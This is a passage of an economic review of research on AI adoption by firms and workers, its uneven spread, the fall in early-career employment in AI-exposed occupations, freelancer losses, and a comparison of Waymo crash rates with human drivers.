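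Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out marketing and accounts. When the Bureau broadened the question, the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once (St. Louis Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, 2026). In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. Applying that ratio to US data from early 2025 would give a rate of 34%, twice what the new question found. The European survey lists eight technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

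Other measures of AI adoption are higher still. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), spending records show 46.6% of businesses using AI. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI.

Yotzov and colleagues also found higher use at younger and more productive firms. The pattern was similar before chatbots. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2024) used a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms' use of five technologies, including machine vision and voice recognition. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, but most very large firms did. Among young firms, use was more common at those with venture capital and plans to grow fast.

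### Workers

In May 2026, 45% of workers in a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they use generative AI for their job (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). The question doesn't require recent or frequent use. When the same survey asks about the past week, the figure is 39.2% (The FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*). Gallup asked about AI in general in February 2026 and found that 50% of workers used it, but only 13% used it every day (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026).

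| Source | Population | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data in Kent Applied | US employers | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp | Businesses in its spending data | Business spending on AI | 46.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | An executive reports active use | 69% |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |
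| The FRED Blog | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job in the past week | 39.2% |
| Gallup in Tech Newsday | US employees | Any AI at work | 50% |

None of these figures measures the rate at which AI has replaced work. The closest measure in the worker surveys is the share of work hours that involve AI, which is far smaller. The FRED Blog reports that in the second quarter of 2026, generative AI assisted 6.3% of all US work hours and, by workers' own estimates, saved 2.2%.

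AI use varies widely between occupations. Bick and colleagues found that 80% of chief executives and 79% of software developers use it, compared with 14% of janitors and 8% of receptionists. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", and found no task for which more than 70% of the people who do it use AI.

Receptionists and customer service representatives adopted AI less than expected. Bick and colleagues used a well-known exposure score to predict adoption rates of 54% for receptionists and 61% for customer service representatives. The actual rate for customer service representatives was 30%. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or less reason to experiment, and that privacy rules may stop them from pasting customers' details into a chatbot.

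Another possible explanation is that the survey asks employed people which of their tasks AI helps them with, so it measures augmentation. If a company installs a voice system that answers the calls a receptionist used to take, no receptionist reports using AI. The occupations with the widest gaps between exposure and use include some where automation is easiest to imagine.

Within occupations, men and younger workers have been quicker to adopt AI. In *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 18,000 Danes in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and early 2024, and linked their answers to government registers of pay and work history. About half of the workers had used ChatGPT, which the study counted as adoption. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. Users already earned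 slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT came out, so using it can't have caused that difference.

Some of these gaps may be closing. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and outside economists, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) guessed users' sex from their first names. Early users were mostly men, but by mid-2025 slightly more than half had typically female names. The study counts anyone who sends messages, and most messages were unrelated to work. Using ChatGPT for work remained more common among educated people in well-paid professions.

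Sex, age, race and education together do little to predict which workers adopt AI. In Bick and colleagues' data, the task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding demographics raises this to 13%, while adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work, while others doing the same tasks hardly use it.

Even a large gap in AI use between men and women can explain little of the variation in who uses it. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of men and women, and 58% of the men and 42% of the women use AI. A worker's sex would then explain less than 3% of the variation. Reweighting early results to match the sex, age and education of the whole workforce corrects for very little of what separates adopters from everyone else.

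### Automation and augmentation in the usage data

Records of chatbot conversations show more about how people use AI than surveys do. Anthropic classifies a conversation with its model Claude as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", and as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude or is trying to learn something.

By this measure, the split between automation and augmentation on Claude's consumer service has moved back and forth. Anthropic (2026) reported in its January Economic Index that 41% of conversations were automated in January 2025, about 49% that August and 45% in November, when 52% were augmented. Anthropic (2026) found a slight further shift towards augmentation in February 2026, as users asked Claude a little more often to check their work or explain something. Businesses that build Claude into their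 own software use it mostly for automation.

Anthropic uses "automation" more broadly than economists do. A lawyer who tells Claude to summarise a contract has automated that step, but still does the rest of the job, and Claude may not have replaced an assistant. Firms' own answers suggest less replacement. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% of the firms using AI said that it only helped with tasks, and 2% said that it had reduced employment.

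OpenAI's study divides messages differently. About 49% asked for information or advice ("asking"), 40% asked for a finished piece of text or code ("doing"), and 11% did neither. Among messages about work, 56% were "doing". That category overlaps with Anthropic's automated conversations, but an hour spent revising a report with ChatGPT would count as "doing" in OpenAI's scheme and as augmentation in Anthropic's.

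Chat records are also hard to match to jobs. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that official job descriptions list for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Most of that editing was probably part of a larger task, such as preparing a legal brief, but the software that classifies chats usually has no information on the user's occupation.

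Rich countries use AI more. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. The gap had widened slightly by February 2026. The OpenAI study found that ChatGPT use was growing fastest in poorer countries, so the Claude figures may partly reflect who chooses Claude.

The same *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that people in countries with low adoption were more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude, even after it allowed for differences in their tasks. Wages alone don't explain this, because replacing an hour of labour saves less where labour is cheap. The few people who use Claude in a poor country are not typical of its workforce. Anthropic describes them as often technical users with specific, valuable applications, so their gains are a poor guide to what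 a Nigerian shopkeeper would gain.

### Do the first adopters gain the most?

According to The FRED Blog's figures, the 39.2% of workers who used generative AI in a given week saved 2.2% of all workers' hours. If they work about as long as everyone else, they saved an average of about 5.6% of their own time. These figures don't show how much time the other 60.8% would save if they adopted it too.

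| Saving by the remaining workers, compared with current users | Total hours saved |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 3.9% |
| The same | 5.6% |
| Twice as much | 9.0% |

An analyst who reports 5.6% assumes that current users are typical. The usual argument that they are not comes from Roy's *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* (1951), which describes a village where people choose between hunting and fishing. Each villager picks the work that pays them more, so the people who fish gain more from fishing instead of hunting than the hunters would. Economists call this selection on gains. Applied to AI, it means that early users are the people AI helps most, so their results will overstate how much everyone else would benefit.

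Worker $i$ adopts AI when $g_i > c_i$, where $g_i$ is what the worker gains from AI each week and $c_i$ is what the worker gives up each week to learn to use it and check its output. Suppose half the workers in an office are experienced and half are novices.

| Worker | Gain from AI | Cost if equal for all | Cost if novices struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | $100 | $150 | $20 |
| Novice | $300 | $150 | $350 |

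If AI produces a gain of $300 for novices and $100 for experienced workers, the average gain is $200. When both groups face equal costs, only the novices adopt, and a study of users finds a gain of $300. When novices find AI's mistakes hard to spot, only the experienced workers adopt, and the study finds $100. Everybody has chosen sensibly in both cases. Roy's logic guarantees that adopters have above-average gains after costs, but productivity studies usually measure gains before costs, which can be above or below average.

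The evidence so far is mixed. In the customer-support study that Lobentanzer reviews, the least skilled agents gained most from AI, while Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use it. If less productive firms also have more to gain, the first adopters are those that gain least, and early results understate AI's benefits. But the pattern among agents may not hold for firms, because a less skilled agent can follow a chatbot's suggestions word for word, while a badly run firm may not manage to install one.

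Bick and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of selection. They assume that everybody doing a given task gains equally from AI and that people differ only in their costs, so the adopters within a task are typical of everyone who does it. Selection can still happen between tasks. If $\omega_t$ is a task's share of all work, $a_t$ the share of workers who use AI for it and $g_t$ the gain for those who do, the total gain is

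$$\sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t$$

If AI raises its users' productivity by 30% in a task where 60% of workers use it, and by 10% in an equally common task where 20% do, the total gain across both tasks is 10%. Multiplying average adoption (40%) by the average of the two gains (20%) gives only 8%, because it ignores that workers use AI more in the task where it helps more.

Selection on gains is easy to confuse with a simpler problem, which is that strong firms may adopt AI first. Those firms would outperform others even if AI did nothing for them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI more broadly perform better commercially, but this could be because they were already stronger.

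McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tried to correct for such differences using Census data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, adopters lost about 1.3 percentage points of productivity. After correcting for which firms chose to adopt, the short-run loss was around 60 points. That seems too large for a typical factory, and corrections of this kind can depend heavily on a minority of firms. Still, the direction of the correction suggests that adopters had better prospects than other firms, which hid much of the damage.

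The losses were worst at older businesses, and about a third of those businesses' losses came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Firms that had adopted before 2017 later grew faster, at least if they survived. McElheran and colleagues call this dip and later rise a J-curve. So even for a single firm, a gain measured in the first year can be misleadingly low. A likely reason is that reorganising takes time. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

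### Early sites in an energy-saving programme

The clearest test of whether early results predict later ones comes from household energy. A company called Opower worked with American utilities to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The utilities chose at random which ones got the letters. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected 111 of these experiments, covering 8.6 million households.

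Allcott used detailed data on households in the first 10 sites to predict the savings in the next 101. The predictions were substantially too high. The early experiments measured the effect correctly at their own sites, but all ten sites had joined early for reasons connected to how well the letters worked. Their results therefore didn't generalize to the later sites, even though ten successful replications would reassure most readers that they did.

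Utilities in more environmentally minded areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more to the letters. Utilities also began with the households that used the most energy, so the savings per household fell as they extended the programme.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's staff produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as they took up AI agents, and that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The study followed the same employees over time, which removes fixed differences between keen and reluctant staff but not the differences between Anthropic and, say, a regional insurer. Anthropic's staff understand the models and have every reason to use them, so the company is as favourable a site for AI as the most environmentally minded utility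 is for an energy-saving programme.

Two differences make it risky to apply Allcott's result directly to AI. Opower's letters were much the same at early and late sites, while a firm that adopts AI in 2027 will get better models than one that adopted in 2024. Late adopters can also copy what worked elsewhere and avoid some of the early losses that McElheran and colleagues found. Early results could therefore understate the gains to later adopters, even if the early adopters were the most suitable firms.

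### Early and late adopters of AI

Few studies estimate AI's benefits separately for early and late adopters. The closest evidence comes from comparing people by how long they have used AI. In February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after also adjusting for model, country and type of use.

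Early adopters may have a higher success rate because they get more out of the technology, as in Allcott's pattern, or only because they have had more practice, in which case today's newcomers will catch up. The comparison leaves out everyone who tried Claude early, found it useless and left. Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, with no measure of how well the user would have done alone, so a higher success rate need not mean a larger gain.

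Bick and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from selection. Current users who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, out of the 4.7 tasks that workers do on average. That difference could be entirely due to selection, since keen people start early. In a better test, they compared workers in the same occupation whose other tasks differed. Most people find AI useful for some of those tasks, so workers who do them have a reason to learn it whether or not they are keen. When the share of their other tasks done with AI was 10 percentage points higher, such workers were about 5 points more likely to use it for a given task.

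That result supports learning as the explanation, provided that keen workers don't move towards tasks that suit AI within their occupation. But it concerns how widely people use AI, and doesn't directly show how much they gain from each use.

Comparing firms that encourage AI use with firms that don't gives a rough view of workers who would not have adopted it by themselves. In another Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that 47% of workers in exposed occupations used AI chatbots where employers did not encourage it, and 83% where they did. Users at encouraging firms reported larger benefits, even though they included many people who would not otherwise have used chatbots. This is some evidence against the idea that reluctant workers have little to gain. But the larger benefits may also reflect the training and in-house chatbots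 that encouraging firms provided, and employers probably encourage AI most where it is useful.

Randomised trials don't settle the matter either, because people assigned a tool can ignore it. In the trial of AI note-takers that Lobentanzer reviews, doctors used the tool in about a third of visits. Suppose such a tool saves an average of one minute per visit across all the visits of doctors who have it. If it has no effect on the visits where they don't use it, it saves about three minutes in each visit where they do. A hospital that makes the tool compulsory might hope to save three minutes in every visit, but the trial doesn't show how much time the tool would save in visits where doctors chose to write their own notes. To measure that, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use the tool in every visit and let the rest choose.

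## Whose jobs have shrunk so far?

Surveys of AI use miss the people who have lost work to it. Payroll records and online CVs come closer to showing who they are. In the United States, these sources show little sign of job losses overall, but the number of people in their early twenties working in occupations exposed to AI has fallen. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

### Employment at ages 22 to 25

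The most detailed figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They measured each occupation's exposure using OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate how susceptible its tasks are to automation by a language model, then sorted occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

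They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall barely affects the totals.

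The 19% measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations fell relative to their employment in other occupations, not the share of their jobs that AI has eliminated. Exposed occupations employed 57% of this age group's workers in November 2022. For every 100 young workers employed then, the number in exposed occupations fell from 57 to about 51, the number in other occupations rose from 43 to about 47, and the total fell by 2%. If AI had no effect on that total and only moved young people from exposed occupations to others, then without AI both groups would have shrunk by 2%, and exposed occupations would now employ about 56 of them. The actual number, about 51, is 9% lower. The comparison gives 19% because it counts each move twice, as a loss to exposed occupations and as a gain to the others.

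Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but that measure wouldn't include graduates who take a less exposed first job. On the other hand, employment grew in every older age group, so total employment among young people might also have grown without AI.

Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Departures among young workers fell after 2022 at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure, but hiring rates in the two groups diverged. Base pay has changed little by comparison, although the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares. Azar and colleagues found lower starting pay for new junior staff at exposed firms, so it is too early to conclude that wages aren't adjusting.

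The 19% estimate doesn't adjust for shocks to individual firms. A firm that loses a big customer may stop hiring in every occupation, and if such firms employ many young people in exposed jobs, the estimate will wrongly attribute the effect to AI. Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of such shocks. With the latest data, that method shows a fall of about 7% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11% in the next fifth. These estimates are fragile. Under the stricter sample rules of the first version, the fall for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with about 11% in the first version itself.

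The adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. If AI leads a consultancy to hire fewer people in every occupation, a comparison within the consultancy will not show the reduction.

ADP's clients are also larger than typical American firms, and the sample contains more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error. In professional, information and financial services, the falls in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment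 growing faster in the most exposed jobs. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. The fall among young office workers in business services therefore seems well supported, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Automation and augmentation

If AI is causing the fall, we would expect the fall to be largest where people use AI in place of a worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which classify each use as automation or augmentation. They compared occupations on automation, augmentation and total use at the same time. Employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower where automation was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and smaller still at older ages. Augmentation had no clear association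 with young people's employment, but employment growth for workers in their forties was about 2 points higher where augmentation was more common.

These measures are rough, since someone who hands a task to Claude may keep the rest of the job. Occupations that rank low on augmentation hardly use Claude at all, which makes them a poor comparison group. Still, high interest rates would not obviously cause a fall in employment that is larger where Claude use is more automated and smaller among older workers, so this pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

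Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals, and complements tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. New graduates have plenty of textbook knowledge but little practice. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, so it may have more to do with education than with AI.

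### Firms that hire people to install AI

The payroll data don't show which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identified adopters in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, and updated their results in May 2026. They used online CVs, mostly from LinkedIn, to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. To find the adopters, they searched almost 200 million job advertisements for mentions of generative AI, then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build it into the firm's work. About 10,400 firms had posted at least one such advertisement, and they made up under 4% of firms but 16% of employment.

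From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. Within the next six quarters, it fell about 9% at adopters relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing much as before. When Hosseini and Lichtinger lined firms up by the date of their first such advertisement, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8% lower after two years. The losses were concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

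Adopters shed these jobs by hiring about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have. About 1.1 fewer juniors also left each quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, based on an average of about five junior hires per quarter before 2023. But that appears to be the average for all firms in the sample, most of them small non-adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so a drop of four is closer to a quarter of their junior hiring. The smaller figure also fits the employment results better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors per quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or roughly 8% of the 226 or so juniors at the average adopter.

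It may seem odd that juniors lose out when experiments keep finding that AI helps inexperienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model explains how both can be true. It splits the change in the junior labour a firm needs into three parts:

$$\Delta L_J = -D + P + R$$

$D$ is the time juniors used to spend on tasks that AI now does, $P$ is the change in the time they need for the tasks they keep, and $R$ is the time they spend on tasks they take over from seniors. Suppose a firm's juniors work 100 hours a week. AI takes over 20 of those hours and makes the juniors 25% more productive in the other 80, so that work now takes 64 hours. With AI's help, they also spend 6 hours on tasks they take over from seniors. The firm then needs 70 hours of junior work, 30% fewer than before, even though every junior who remains is more productive.

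An experiment that gives juniors an AI assistant and a fixed set of tasks measures only the 25%. The example also assumes the firm sells the same amount as before. If lower costs brought in 43% more business, the firm would need 100 hours again.

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for signs of these changes in the tasks listed in job advertisements. After ChatGPT came out, tasks exposed to AI became less common in junior advertisements at adopting firms than at other firms, relative to their earlier levels, but not in senior ones. The result for juniors is only marginally significant. They found no sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks.

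However, junior employment began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, and not hiring someone now is cheaper than laying them off in two years. The researchers can't test this directly. If they are right, some of the jobs disappeared before AI could do the work, and an analyst who credits AI with a saving for each lost job is counting gains that haven't arrived. If firms overestimated AI, some of those gains may never arrive and hiring may recover.

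### Rival explanations

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and the new data largely rule them out as the main cause. The gap in young people's employment kept widening long after rates had peaked. Occupations exposed to AI are also generally less sensitive to interest rates than others such as construction, and adjusting for this barely changes the payroll estimate. The sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of what happened to office work. But Hosseini and Lichtinger checked how firms responded to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021, and the firms that later adopted AI did not cut junior employment more than others.

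The post-pandemic hiring cycle explains at most part of the decline. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected afterwards. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. A return to normal doesn't explain the other 17, which came later. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, where the boom was strongest.

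A more general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out. Since 2022, American firms have both hired and dismissed fewer people, which hurts those who don't yet have a job. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on hiring at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

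Adjusting for education changes the estimates most. The table shows how far employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, after different adjustments.

| Adjustment | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8% | 17.4% |
| Remote work | 15.2% | 18.5% |
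| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| All three | 8.0% | 5.1% |

With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether that is evidence against AI as the cause depends on why education matters. Students who went through school and college during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have responded by hiring fewer graduates. In that case, adjusting for education is right, and most of the gap has little to do with AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for degrees removes the effect the researchers are looking for. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because more and less exposed occupations overlap little in education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

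Remote work may be the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people instead. The paper uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly the ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When the two are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI mostly vanishes.

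They also looked at actual remote work and found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations. Remote work could account for some of Hosseini and Lichtinger's result too, since earlier research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

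Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll data and got the opposite result. Including remote work strengthened the association between AI exposure and junior hiring, while remote work no longer predicted a fall. One possible reason is that the payroll analysis identifies juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler's uses job and career history. Another is that AI exposure and remote work overlap so much that the result depends on the few occupations where only one is present. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have jobs exposed to AI but hard to do from home. In the payroll data, young people's employment also grew more slowly in such jobs, which is hard to attribute to remote work. The newest data therefore weaken the objection but don't settle it, because the results from the two large datasets conflict.

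Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, covering 11 exposed occupations, and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay up to December 2024. As in the US, early-career employment fell in several of these occupations. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. Their estimates imply that AI adoption explains at most about 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment, or about a quarter. They also rule out average effects on earnings and working hours larger than 2%.

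Part of the conflict with Hosseini and Lichtinger may come from how each study defines adoption. The Danish study counts employers that encourage their workers to use chatbots, while Hosseini and Lichtinger count only American firms that have advertised for someone to install AI. About 43% of the Danish workplaces met the first definition, and under 4% of the American firms met the second. Encouragement probably leads mostly to augmentation. If Danish firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they were using it yet, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect.

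The researchers can't answer the Danish objection with the new payroll data, because ADP's records don't identify firms, so they can't match the records to firms' AI use. They could only compare states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but those states differ from the rest in many other ways. However, the Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, and AI improved a great deal in that time.

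Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their new version, that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause. That caution seems right about the size of the effect, since AI could explain anywhere from a small share of the fall to nearly all of it. But it would be surprising if AI had no part in a fall that has continued for more than three years and follows automated use.

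### Freelancers

Freelance work responds faster than employment because a customer who wants fewer articles can stop ordering them. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for short projects, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected fields, and earned 5.2% less. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared earlier in 2022. Since the two groups had similar losses at different times, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

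High quality did not protect freelancers from the losses on any measure that Hui and colleagues used, and there was some evidence that the best freelancers lost more. The measures were past earnings, number of jobs, success rate, hourly rate and a badge that Upwork gives to its best performers. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, an article by the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the losses were "especially pronounced" among experienced freelancers with higher prices.

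This differs from the evidence from firms, where seniors have kept their jobs. The cost test suggests one reason. If AI can produce an acceptable article for a few cents, a customer saves more by dropping a writer who charges $200 than one who charges $50. An expensive freelancer on Upwork sells only the article, while a senior employee also deals with clients, checks other people's work and decides what the firm should write about. The firm still needs somebody to do those things when AI does the writing.

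Later evidence from Upwork fits this account. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, measured how well freelancers' profiles and hourly rates predict demand for their work. After ChatGPT came out, skills and experience mattered less and price mattered more in the job categories most exposed to AI. Customers seem to have begun treating freelancers in those categories as more interchangeable.

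The earlier study's data end in April 2023, when the models were far weaker than today's, so 2% and 5.2% are out of date as estimates of the total effect. Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had an active profile at that point, which leaves out anyone who had already given up. They also couldn't see whether freelancers made up the lost income elsewhere.

### What this mix means for the gains

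In firms, the jobs that have shrunk so far are mostly those of young people who cost less to employ than their colleagues. Multiplying the number of lost jobs by the saving on an average job therefore overestimates what firms save. Suppose an average employee costs a firm $90,000 a year, a junior costs $55,000, and AI can do either one's work for $15,000. The saving is $75,000 for an average job but only $40,000 for a junior one. Juniors also take up their seniors' time, as Lambert and Schindler's model assumes. If supervising a junior takes $12,000 of a senior's time each year, the saving rises to $52,000, ignoring what the firm loses by training fewer future seniors. The estimate based on an average job is still 44% too high.

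For freelance writing and design, the error may go the other way. If the people who lose work charge more than average, estimates based on average prices understate how much customers save per job, and a single correction for "junior workers" would be wrong.

Because firms have mostly cut hiring, the savings also come only as fast as people leave. If a quarter of a firm's 100 juniors leave each year and it replaces half of them, it saves about 12 salaries in the first year, however good its AI is. If only 5% leave, it saves two or three. So early job losses will tend to fall on occupations with high turnover. The evidence on quit rates suggested that people seldom leave jobs that pay a worker rent, so the jobs lost early may pay smaller rents than the ones that machines eliminated between 1980 and 2016. If so, lost rents would cancel less of the saving than Acemoglu and Restrepo's 35% implies,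 at least for now.

Layoff counts will miss most of the people affected. If AI has reduced the number of junior analyst jobs, someone who applies for 60 of them and gets none has lost something because of AI without being laid off. Subtracting only the losses of laid-off workers will therefore overstate the net benefit.

The gain in workplace safety is likely to be small. When an industrial robot takes over welding or lifting, workers no longer risk burns or back injuries from those tasks. Exposed occupations mostly involve desk work, such as software development and bookkeeping, where such injuries are uncommon. Language models have hardly affected more physically demanding work such as manual labour, cleaning and healthcare, which is in the least exposed fifth of occupations in the payroll data.

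AI could even increase injuries if it pushes young people into physical work. Suppose the yearly number of injuries per 100 workers is 0.5 in office jobs, 5 in warehouse jobs, and 2.5 in the average job. An analyst who uses the average would expect automating 1,000 jobs to prevent 25 injuries a year. If they are all office jobs, automation prevents only 5. If 200 of the people who would have held those jobs work in warehouses instead, they will have 10 injuries a year, so the total rises by 5.

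## Do driverless taxis replace dangerous drivers or careful ones?

A driverless taxi does the work of someone who drives for a living, but most studies of its safety compare it with all drivers. In the invented country with three kinds of driver, that mismatch made the estimate more than five times too high. Real taxi drivers may be much less careful than the invented ones, and real robotaxis do a lot of their driving late at night, when people crash most, so the real error could be small, or the estimate could even be too low.

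### Against the average driver

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 to 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It leaves out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's rate of crashes of the kind reported to police was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

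| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference, all crashes | Waymo's difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −75% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −78% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo injury crashes |
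| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, too few for that row to be informative. In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage is small for all crashes but close to the other cities' for injury crashes. This may be because people in the San Francisco area report fewer minor crashes. More than half of the crashes in police records there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the law also sets a lower damage threshold for reporting. If that is the reason, the injury figures better show how much Waymo's advantage varies between cities. It varies little by that measure, although the whole comparison includes only 14 Waymo injury crashes.

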